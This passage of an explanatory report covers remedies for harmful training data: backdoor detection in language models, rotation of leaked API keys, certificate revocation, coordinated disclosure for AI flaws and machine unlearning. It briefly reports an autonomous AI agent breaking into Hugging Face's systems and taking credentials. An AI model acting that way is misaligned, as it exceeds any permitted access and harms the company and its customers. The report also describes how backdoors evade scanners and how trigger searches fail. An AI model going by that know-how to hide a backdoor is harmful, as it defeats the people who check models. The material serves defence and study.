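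An investigator might reasonably test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it alone. Clarke and colleagues' result means that a batch can pass this test and still be dangerous when combined with other data. However, clean training does not always strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues included clean examples in the same training run as the planted ones, whereas Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data after the backdoor had formed, which slowly weakened it.

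### Finding a backdoor without the data

Without the training data, people who download a model would have to find any backdoor in the weights. Microsoft announced a scanner to do this in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026). The scanner relies on the model having memorised some of the planted examples. It tries to make the model reproduce them, then looks for a trigger in the output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

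Those are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a one-in-four chance of clearing all 13. Even an error rate of one in a hundred would produce about 29,000 false alarms across the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face.

The method also depends on the planted examples appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports testing this on a model with a backdoor involving an obsession with fictional franchises such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

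Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors for *ToxScreen*, to compare methods under realistic conditions. In these conditions, the investigator has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model and does not know whether there is a backdoor. Three methods that use mathematical optimisation to search for a trigger never found the planted one, but they did find other strings that broke the model's safeguards.

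A much simpler method did better. It tried about 24,000 candidate words or word pieces one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list. An investigator in the field wouldn't know whether the list included the trigger. That is plausible for a single common word and much less so for a phrase, and no list of words will capture a trigger that consists of a topic or a style of writing. Hughes and colleagues noticed that some of their models had become unusually easy to talk out of their safeguards in general, which could justify a closer look at a model even when nobody can find the trigger.

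### Telling the traces apart

An investigator who has both the item and the weights is in the best position. They can compute p for the item and for similar material that the model cannot have been trained on, as Cooper and colleagues did with the 2025 books. A large gap between the two values is strong evidence that the model holds a copy. If there is no gap, they can try longer prompts, allow for small differences in wording and fine-tune the model, but they can never be sure that a stronger test would also find nothing. Current methods cannot distinguish an item that left no trace from one whose trace is too faint to detect.

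Anyone can test whether a model answers questions about a dangerous subject, but showing that certain documents are responsible requires training a second model without them. Wei et al. and Creţu et al. could do this because they built their own models at a modest scale. Doing it for a large released model would be enormously expensive.

Abuse images are the hardest case to test because checking whether a model holds a copy would require possessing the original picture, which is illegal for most people. A successful test would also create another illegal image. A fingerprint match like those LAION found proves that the picture was in the training data but doesn't show whether the model's weights still hold it.

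## Why does replacing a leaked key work, and which material has no equivalent?

Credential rotation means cancelling a leaked key or password and issuing a new one. Once cancelled, the old credential stops working, whether a thief finds it in the model's weights, in the dataset or on the web page it came from. The owner therefore does not need to know whether a model has memorised it. No other remedy for harmful training data works as completely after release, but rotation works only for a narrow class of material.

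An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends to an online service to identify the account it is acting for. The service checks the key against its own records on every request, as a bank does with a card number. Cancelling the key changes those records.

Suppose a company's key for a mail service ends up in an open-weight model, and 10,000 people download the model and make 300 derivatives from it. Anyone who extracts the key from one of these copies still has to send it to the mail service, which will refuse it once the company has replaced it. Replacing the key means changing one database entry, and the company doesn't have to find anyone who holds the weights. This works even though the model has none of the three things revocation requires, because the issuer, the signal and the checker are all at the mail service.

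### From detection to notification

Replacing a leaked key usually begins with a scanner. Many services give their keys a recognisable format (Google's begin with "AIza"), so software can search text for strings in that format. A match may be an invented example from a manual or a key that stopped working years ago, so some scanners also test it on the service. If the key works, the owner or the service cancels it. The owner then creates a new key and installs it in every program that used the old one.

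Cancelling a key prevents further use but does not show what anyone did with it beforehand. The owner therefore checks the service's logs for unfamiliar requests, starting from the date of the leak, not its discovery. An intruder may also have used the old key to create a second one, which would still work after the cancellation. If someone has read customers' data, the owner needs to tell those customers. Hugging Face was at this stage when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and accessed several credentials, and the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. It promised to contact any affected parties directly.

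GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises people who discover a leaked key to cancel or replace it first, though they often want to start by deleting the text. GitHub, the largest site for hosting program code, cannot delete anything from copies of the project on other people's machines, and a colleague with an old copy may upload the key again by accident. Deletion can even help a thief, who can find the key by comparing an old copy with the cleaned one. LAION faced the same problem with its links to abuse images. Once the key no longer works, GitHub adds, deleting the text may not be worth the trouble.

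GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) suggests that users consider creating a new key before they report the old one for cancellation, since programs that rely on the old key would otherwise stop working. A short overlap is reasonable if nobody seems to have misused the old key. If a thief is using it now, interrupting service usually does less harm than leaving the key active.

### Live keys in Common Crawl

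*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the company Truffle Security searched for working keys in Common Crawl, the web archive from which LAION-5B and CommonPool took their links. The company ran its scanner, TruffleHog, on the December 2024 archive, which held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages. It counted a key or password as live only if the scanner could use it to log in to the service it belonged to.

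It found 11,908 live secrets on 2.76 million pages, and 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page. One key, for a service called WalkScore, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. A model is more likely to memorise a key repeated this often than one that appeared once. Nearly 1,500 keys were for the mailing service Mailchimp, and a thief could have used them to send fraudulent email in a company's name.

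Truffle Security contacted the services whose customers were most affected instead of writing to roughly 12,000 website owners. It would have had to explain to the owners what a secret was and persuade them to replace it, and its emails might have looked like spam. Together, Truffle Security and the services cancelled or replaced several thousand keys. They could do this without waiting for each customer to understand the problem.

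The article's title claims more than its evidence supports. Leon scanned Common Crawl, not DeepSeek's training data. Common Crawl publishes many snapshots of the web, and developers choose among them, filter the pages and remove duplicates. A key in the December 2024 snapshot may therefore not have been in a particular model's training data. Even if it was, the model may not have memorised it.

The same company later scanned public datasets on Hugging Face, including well-known collections on which developers trained open models. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey) reports 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 of the datasets. The Dolma collections from the research institute AllenAI contained 28,110 live credentials. Many datasets are partly copies of one another, and 44% of the credentials appeared in more than one.

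The most widely copied key, for a service called Infura, came from a ChatGPT conversation. Someone pasted it into the chat, a public collection of chat logs captured it, and other people copied the collection until the key was in 1,131 datasets. Ayrey writes that revoking it at the source "does nothing about the other 1,130 copies". The text stays in those datasets, but Ayrey concludes that a revoked key is a harmless string. Keys often leak through chat logs. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports 34 different real keys that users had typed into recorded chats, and withholds the list because some still worked.

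Models can reproduce keys as well as store them. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) reported between 395 and 698 plausible secrets from each of five code-writing models, although a string in the right format can still be invented. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues have since recovered real credentials from commercial systems (*Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs*, 2026). Neither result is a concern for an owner who has already replaced the key.

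### Keys that stay valid for years

Many owners never replace a leaked key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of a set of secrets from public code that the company confirmed as working in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026. The figure was nearly 70% a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of the surviving secrets stopped working during that year. GitGuardian found that more recent leaks were more likely to be still valid, at 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. The company sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it tested the same secrets repeatedly, which is better evidence than a survey of what firms say they do.

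Owners often don't replace a leaked key because they don't know what will break without it. They may have copied it into several projects, built it into packaged software and shared it with suppliers. Warnings don't solve this. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million emails about leaked secrets in 2025, and Hugging Face also emails people who upload a working key. Ayrey thinks so many keys in the datasets were still live largely because people ignored warnings.

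A service can act even when a key's owner does nothing, as Google eventually did. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps were not secrets and could appear in the public code of a web page. Then it launched the programming interface for its Gemini models. If a developer switched Gemini on for a project, the project's old Maps key could also give access to Gemini, and Google gave no warning. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon reports 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 Common Crawl, some of them Google's own. The keys had been harmless when the pages went online, and they became dangerous without any change to the pages or to any dataset or model that had copied them.

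Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites one developer's report of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a key's theft. On 19 June 2026, Gemini began rejecting standard keys that their owners had not restricted to particular services, and Google planned to reject all other standard keys by September. The June change stopped leaked unrestricted keys from working with Gemini, including any that a model had memorised, and it protected owners who did not know their keys had leaked.

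### Web certificates and expiry dates

Cancelling a key works well when the service that issued it also does the checking. Cancelling a web certificate can be less reliable because somebody else has to check. A certificate is a signed file that a website uses to prove its identity to a browser. It states that a certain cryptographic key belongs to the site, which keeps the matching private key secret. If the private key leaks, a thief can impersonate the site. The owner can then ask the certificate authority that issued the certificate to revoke it. The authority publishes the revocation, but each visitor's browser is responsible for checking it.

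Browsers often did not check whether a certificate had been revoked. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that no mobile browser ever checked. Chrome used a list that covered only 0.35% of revoked certificates. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate if it requested the certificate's status and received no answer.

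Browser makers chose not to refuse every certificate they could not check, because a fault at a certificate authority would then have made working websites unreachable, and users would have blamed the browser. But a thief on the victim's wireless network could block the query and so turn off the check. Liu and colleagues also describe a deadlock in which website owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely revoked.

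Checking has improved since then. Firefox now downloads a compact list of revoked certificates that Mozilla updates every 12 hours, while Chrome still relies on a selected list of high-risk ones. The industry has nevertheless moved towards short lifetimes. Every certificate has an end date, which a browser can check against the clock without contacting a server. Certificate authorities and browser makers voted, with none opposed, to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The measure they passed, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), describes revocation checks as unreliable and the enforcement of end dates as "incredibly reliable". According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, the limit has been 200 days since 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027.

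If a private key leaks at a random point in a certificate's life, the thief can use it for half the certificate's lifetime on average. That is 199 days under the old limit and 23.5 days under the 47-day limit, provided the owner creates a new private key at each renewal.

*Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at GitGuardian and Google, identified 2,622 leaked private keys whose certificates were still valid in September 2025. The researchers sent more than 4,300 emails to warn owners and received 54 answers. They then asked the certificate authorities to revoke the certificates. When they checked the certificates with Firefox's revocation-checking system in January 2026, 58% had expired, 18.5% were listed as revoked and 3% still passed. The system did not cover most of the others.

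About three times as many certificates expired as were revoked, even after a determined campaign to get them revoked. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of expiry, because the system checks the date first and some certificates counted as expired may also have been revoked. Some owners may also have obtained a new certificate for the same leaked key. Ferry and colleagues found one key linked to 4,614 certificates over three years.

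Expiry can therefore replace revocation only where someone checks the date. A developer could write an end date into a model's files, but, as with a revocation notice, no software on the user's machine would have to enforce it. People using a browser want it to reject expired certificates because they would be the thief's victims, whereas someone who wants a model for its harmful material has a reason to avoid the check.

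### Does an outside party decide whether the item still works?

This test applies to everything else in training data. An item can be cancelled only if an outside party decides whether it works, because that party can then make all copies useless at once.

| Material | Who decides whether it still works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password or API key | The service it opens | Passes |
| Payment card number | The bank that issued the card | Passes |
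| National identity number | Many organisations, often without asking the issuer | Passes in part |
| Face, home address or medical record | Nobody | Fails |
| Abuse image | Nobody | Fails |
| Laboratory method | Nobody | Fails |
| Backdoor trigger | The model, on the user's own machine | Fails |

The bank cards in CommonPool are therefore among the easier items to deal with, because the bank can cancel and replace each card, which would have expired within a few years anyway. The CVs in the same dataset have no issuer who could cancel or replace them.

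A national identity number is harder to classify because organisations use it to match records to people, and some also treat knowledge of the number as evidence of identity. In the United States, the Social Security Administration gives people new numbers only in limited circumstances. Even then, the old number still matters, since banks, employers and hospitals may hold records under it. It would be more effective for those organisations to stop accepting the number as proof of identity. The number would remain in every dataset and model that contains it, but someone who found it there could do much less with it, as with Google's old keys after Gemini stopped accepting them.

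Whether a leaked photograph of a face can be made useless also depends on how it is used. A bank that lets customers log in with their faces can stop doing so, and a stolen photograph will then no longer open the account. But no bank or government can prevent an image generator from drawing the person in the photograph. Someone whose home address leaks can move, and people in danger from a violent former partner sometimes do. Moving resembles replacing a key, but it is a great burden on the victim, and the old address still reveals where they used to live and perhaps who still lives there.

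Replacing a leaked cryptographic key does not always work. A login key is useless once the service refuses it, but a key that decrypts messages works on any copy of them without a service's permission. Ferry and colleagues note that a thief with a leaked private key may be able to read past web traffic, especially from before websites widely adopted a protection called forward secrecy. If the thief has already recorded that traffic, replacing the key protects only what the site sends afterwards.

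A laboratory method works because of chemistry or biology, so no authority can invalidate it. Suppliers can refuse to sell certain materials to a suspicious customer, which may stop someone from carrying out the method, but not if they already have the materials or can get them elsewhere.

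## What do vulnerability disclosure rules offer when there is no patch to force?

Someone can still warn the people who hold a model that learned from an abuse image or a laboratory method, even though no authority can cancel the image or method itself. Software makers face a similar problem to developers of open-weight models, because when a researcher finds a security flaw in a program, copies are usually already running on machines the maker doesn't control. Over about 30 years, the software industry has developed a practice for such warnings called coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time. The prospect of publication pushes the maker to produce a patch. With harmful training data there may be no patch, so the rules need a different purpose.

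### From private report to public notice

The finder of a software flaw first writes to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the program. If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors share the flaw, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how it checks the report, decides whether to take the case, contacts the vendor and plans a public notice. The flaw usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue so that people can refer to it unambiguously. The vendor writes a patch, and users learn from the notice what to install.

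Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor does so, the team waits another 30 days to publish the details so that users can install it. If no patch appears, the team publishes on day 90, though it may wait up to 14 more days if the vendor has promised a patch within that time. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

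Before adopting the deadline, Google's researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date. Many patches took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadline. Other critics have long considered deadlines too generous. When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule in 2000, the security specialist Alan Paller told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC defends publishing without a patch by arguing that finders who see no responsible route often publish by themselves to force the vendor to act.

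Both deadlines assume that the vendor can make a fix and that users will install it.

### A model with nothing to install

For an open-weight model, the closest thing to a patch is a new set of weights that no longer reproduces the harmful material. Retraining from scratch without that material could cost as much as training the original model, and Creţu and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests it might not remove a dangerous ability. A 90-day deadline can get a slow vendor to act sooner, but it doesn't help when nobody knows how to fix the problem.

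Disclosure rules allow exceptions for hard cases. Google Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors. Such an extension only makes sense if a fix is coming. If a vendor announces that it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details under the label "WontFix" and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug, open to public discussion. Under this rule, prompts that make a model recite medical records would be published because nobody could stop them from working.

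Google Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because its reports usually describe only one step of a longer attack that still takes a lot of skilled work, and because a patch tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. Neither reason applies well to open-weight models, since a prompt that extracts someone's record needs no further work and will keep working on every old copy.

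Getting fixes installed is a problem even for software. Willis (2025), of the same Google team, describes what happens when one company's code is part of another company's product. A chipmaker can fix its driver, but the phone's owner is still exposed until the phone maker passes on the fix and the owner installs it. Open-weight models form similar chains, from the base model through fine-tuned and merged versions to the apps built on them. But while a phone maker knows whose chips it bought, the owner of a merged model may not know every model it was derived from. The original developer has no list of the models derived from its own, so a notice might never reach the people running the affected copies.

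Even when there is no patch, a disclosure deadline can force a developer to take other steps. Within 45 days, the developer can stop distributing the model, ask hosting sites to remove it, get leaked keys cancelled, warn the makers of the best-known derivatives, and check whether its other models were trained on the same data. Without a deadline, a reluctant developer may put these steps off, just as vendors used to put off patches.

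### Warning some readers and tipping off others

If a notice is published that a model can reproduce patients' records, a hospital can stop using that model, but a blackmailer also learns which of the millions of models on Hugging Face to download and keep. Attackers also learn from notices about software, but that information becomes less useful as users install the patch, while information about a model stays useful for as long as anyone has a copy.

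Delaying disclosure can do more harm with models than with software, however, because there is no later patch for the copies people download during the 45 days. If a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b, with 3 million downloads a month, turned out to contain harmful material, waiting would allow about 4.5 million more downloads under CERT/CC's deadline and 9 million under Google's, many of them by automated systems. Attackers may also learn of the material despite the secrecy. Google Project Zero reports growing evidence that they find or buy many of the same software flaws that defenders report. And the people whose records are in the model can't take precautions until someone tells them.

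The case for delaying disclosure depends on what people can do before the problem becomes public. Services can cancel exposed keys. Child-protection groups can get abuse images removed from the websites that still carry them, and hosting sites can prepare to remove a model and its known mirrors on the same day. These steps work better before publicity leads many people to make copies. Once they are finished, further delay protects hardly anyone, because no patch is coming. For most harmful material, this suggests a delay of days or a few weeks, shorter than either standard deadline.

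The finder can also publish in stages. Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has been trying out an early announcement, made within about a week of the private report. It names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The team thinks attackers learn almost nothing from this, since all complex software has flaws and they would still have to find this one. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, has mixed feelings about the idea. A similar notice about a model would be somewhat riskier, because anyone with the weights can search them in private for as long as they like, but it would still let cautious users hold off downloading.

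How much detail to add later depends on the material. Once a service has cancelled a leaked key, publishing the key does little harm. A backdoor is harder to judge. Publishing the trigger lets people who run the model block it and tells the attacker who planted it nothing new, but it also lets anyone else use the trigger against an operator who missed the notice. With hazardous knowledge, a list of the dangerous questions that a model answers well would mostly help people who want to misuse it.

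### How the LAION-5B finding came out

The discovery of abuse images in LAION-5B broadly followed the pattern of coordinated disclosure, with child-protection bodies acting as coordinator. Thiel told Hendrix that an outside party had noticed suspicious content in the dataset, failed to get anyone to act, and then come to his group at Stanford. The first sample produced no matches with known abuse images, but Thiel began a systematic search in about September 2023 and published his findings on 20 December.

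Before publication, the researchers reported the addresses of the images to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, removal was in progress when the findings came out. LAION had taken the dataset offline the day before. The people best placed to remove the images therefore had their locations before the public learned of them.

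This dealt with the websites and the main copy of the dataset, but did much less about copies already downloaded. Research groups that had downloaded the pictures now had reason to think they possessed illegal ones, and Thiel thought nobody was quite sure how the law applied to a thousand abuse images among nearly six billion files. Least was done about the models, where Thiel believed most of the harm lay. His report had called for an end, where feasible, to the distribution of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. He estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on it, but nine days after publication he knew of no hosting platform that had removed any.

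LAION withdrew its dataset before publication, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on its main download page for another eight months. A private report to the sites hosting the models, with its own deadline, might have shortened that delay, since removing a page requires no technical repair.

### Reporting schemes built for AI

Someone who finds harmful material in a model often has no obvious place to report it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a process modelled on software disclosure but meant for flaws in machine-learning models, including ones that are not security holes. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues for an independent body to oversee AI incident reports and advise those affected. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook for companies to share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them (Axios, *Feds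 debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*, 2025).

Participants in a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI put forward a more detailed plan, asking for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes and better ways to share the reports' contents. Longpre and colleagues made the case in a 2025 paper. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the sharing could work. A central body would label each report with the models it concerns, and anyone could subscribe to a label, so Meta, for instance, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". People who had fine-tuned Llama 3.3 could also subscribe, so warnings would reach makers of derivatives whom the developer can't name, if they know which model theirs came from and care enough to sign up.

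Many of the same people have now built such a system, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. The channels differed widely, with 7 fields on one form and 53 on another. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and there was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw. FLARE-AI replaces the repeated paperwork with one online form with six required fields. It produces a machine-readable report and, if the reporter agrees, sends it to the relevant developers, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter can also download the report instead, and the system keeps no copy by default.

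FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, among other places. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team will review the reports and, where warranted, contact all the affected vendors. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on that team, says people who report a flaw to one vendor usually don't check whether other companies' products have it too. A coordinator can check those products if it can identify their makers.

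FLARE-AI accepts reports about any kind of flaw, so a memorised medical record would qualify. It does less for people downstream, because Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work, and most harmful training data spreads in these ways. They have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster responses.

### Can a flawed model get a CVE number?

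Security staff use CVE numbers to check whether their systems contain a known flaw. If a model with harmful training data had a CVE number, cloud firms and other businesses could check for it in the same way, even if the only advice attached was to stop using the model.

People disagree about whether a model trained on harmful data has a vulnerability at all. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) uses CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A model that recites private records could easily fit that definition. NVIDIA, which publishes open-weight models as well as making chips, argues instead in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that memorising data is normal behaviour for models, and that the fault lies with an application that fails to limit queries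 or filter output. It allows one possible exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor.

NVIDIA's argument applies better to hosted models than to downloaded ones, because anyone who runs the weights themselves also controls the application around them and can leave out the filters. Memorisation also varies far more between models and between books than NVIDIA implies, as Cooper and colleagues found, so it is useful to know that a particular model can recite a particular file. NVIDIA's stronger point is that the catalogue exists to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix.

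So far the CVE programme has favoured NVIDIA's position. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for 1 October describe a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. The working group behind it said most problems arise in applications, not in the models. The draft concentrated on bugs in loading model files and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Existing entries show the same emphasis. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) classed about 2,000 of roughly 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI, and roughly two-thirds of these involved traditional software flaws.

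In 2026 the CVE Program has focused on ordinary software flaws rather than flaws in models. At a public forum on 30 July, the CVE Program (2026) discussed how to handle the large number of software flaws that AI tools are finding, but set no policy on flaws in models. The engineer Jerry Gamblin expects about 70,000 new entries this year, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Forum participants complained of duplicate and false reports, and of the difficulty of matching a flaw in one component to all the products that contain it. Such matching would be much harder for merged models whose source models are unknown.

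### Permission to test

Someone reporting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needs evidence, but Longpre and colleagues point out that merely possessing or submitting that evidence may be illegal. Of the 12 reporting channels they surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this legal risk. The FLARE-AI form starts with a question about whether the report involves CSAM. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.

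Testing whether a model can generate abuse images is risky for the same reason, since a successful test creates one. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that a US district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images but does not protect producing them, which leaves testers with little protection. In Britain, CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) said developers could not run such safety tests because of their criminal liability.

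The UK has since changed its law. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, passed in April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A factsheet from the UK government (2026) describes a "Technology Testing Defence", which lets a minister permit chosen organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. The Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the power to test and wants to examine models before and after release.

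Researchers get this protection only if the minister uses that power. The new offence had not come into force in August 2026, and the law firm DWF noted in July that parts of the Act still needed further regulations.

The Act could also give a private report more force. A hosting company does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know the file was an illegal generator and removes it promptly once it knows. After a finder reports the file, the company can no longer say it didn't know, so it has a strong reason to remove the file quickly, with or without a patch. But the offence covers only generators that someone has made or adapted for abuse. The government says it will not criminalise AI developers, and a general-purpose model would not be covered merely because its training data contained abuse images.

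## Can a released model be made to forget?

The most direct way to patch a model trained on harmful data would be machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers first studied it because privacy laws let people ask companies to erase their data, which a model may have memorised. Developers now also hope to use it to remove dangerous abilities. Methods that need less computation than full retraining mostly hide what a model knows, and a little further training restores that knowledge.

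### What counts as forgetting

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million documents and then learns that one of them is a stolen medical record. The surest remedy is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch. Developers can instead try to make the existing model forget the record, which is called unlearning. But it makes no sense to require an unlearned model to be identical to a retrained one, because training starts from random weights and takes the documents in a random order, so even two runs on the same data give different models.

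*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines exact unlearning as a process in which training with a record and then unlearning it must produce every possible model with the same probability as training without the record. Nobody can confirm this by inspecting the weights, because the same data can produce models with different weights. The proof depends on the training procedure, so people who download a corrected model have to trust the developer's account of the training.

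Approximate unlearning accepts a small difference from retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, limit the difference with two numbers, ε and δ. Take any group of possible models, such as all those that complete a certain patient's name with the right diagnosis. Let P be the probability that unlearning produces a model in that group, and Q the probability that retraining without the record does. The method passes if, for every such group,

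P ≤ e^ε × Q + δ and Q ≤ e^ε × P + δ.

If ε is 0.1, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5% (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105), apart from the small allowance δ for rare failures. Someone who studies the model will then learn almost nothing about whether the record was ever in the data. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

Even if the weights end up close to those of a retrained model, they can still reveal that a record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which one weight is exactly zero unless a particular record is in the data. Shrinking that weight to 0.001 still reveals that the record was there. Their method therefore also adds randomness during training to mask whatever the correction leaves behind. They prove their guarantee for linear models, which make predictions by adding up weighted inputs, and the possible error grows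 with each removal. Language models are much more complicated. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, note that the approximate methods used on them offer no formal guarantee, so researchers can judge these methods only by testing.

### Retraining one part at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues also devised a method of exact unlearning that takes less computation, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data at random into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. Each document influences only one model, so removing it means retraining only that model. The developer also adds each shard's data in slices, saving the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last save before the document was added. For a single removal,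 slicing reduces the average retraining computation by at most a third.

With 20 equal shards, removing one document means retraining on 5% of the data. The saving soon disappears if there are many documents scattered across the shards. Any given shard has a 95% chance of not containing a particular document, so its chance of containing none of 100 documents is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The expected share of shards that need retraining is

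1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

In the experiments, sharding stopped saving time once there were more than about three removals per shard, which is 60 for 20 shards.

LAION removed 2,236 suspect links from its dataset. By the same formula, removing that many pictures with half the computation of full retraining would have required more than 3,200 shards. But smaller shards give each model less training data. Even on simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than five percentage points when they used more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, SISA with 20 shards handled 39 removals only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. It also lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy on a lenient measure that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

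A developer who can predict which documents people will want removed can group them in a few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest this for users who are especially likely to request erasure. It doesn't help with abuse images or stolen records, since a developer who could identify those in advance would leave them out. A developer can also limit the damage by starting from a base model trained on public data and using shards only for the later training. In one test with ten shards, this brought the loss on the lenient measure below one point. However, the guarantee then doesn't cover anything learned during the base model's training, which is when a large language model does most of its learning.

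*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's exact guarantee also requires removal requests to be independent of the models the developer has already released. Requests to remove harmful data often won't be, because a person may ask for removal only after seeing the model reproduce their record. The paper proposes a modified scheme that still gives a guarantee in such cases.

SISA must also be in place before training starts, so developers can't apply it to a model they have already trained in the usual way. Researchers are still developing it for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). Releasing a large language model as 20 separately trained models would make it much more expensive to run, and probably worse.

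### Adjusting the finished weights

Most work on making language models forget alters the finished weights. The developer prepares a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep.

The oldest approach, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises it. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on the retain set, a method known as gradient difference, which minimises

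−(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set).

*K-Bench* (2026), a comparison of thirteen unlearning methods, warns that those that alter the weights can badly damage a model's general abilities. Gradient ascent is particularly prone to this because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability and so has no upper limit. Cutting a passage's probability from 50% to 25% raises the loss by the same amount as cutting it from one in a million to one in two million. The training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the passage has become practically impossible to obtain.

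Negative preference optimisation (2024) was designed to prevent this collapse. It uses the ratio, r, of the probability the model now gives a passage to the probability the original model gave it. The simplest version minimises a quantity proportional to log(1 + r). Halving r from 1 to 0.5 lowers the logarithm by about 0.29, but halving it from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers it by only 0.0005. Training therefore changes the model less once the passage has become unlikely, which leaves more of the model intact.

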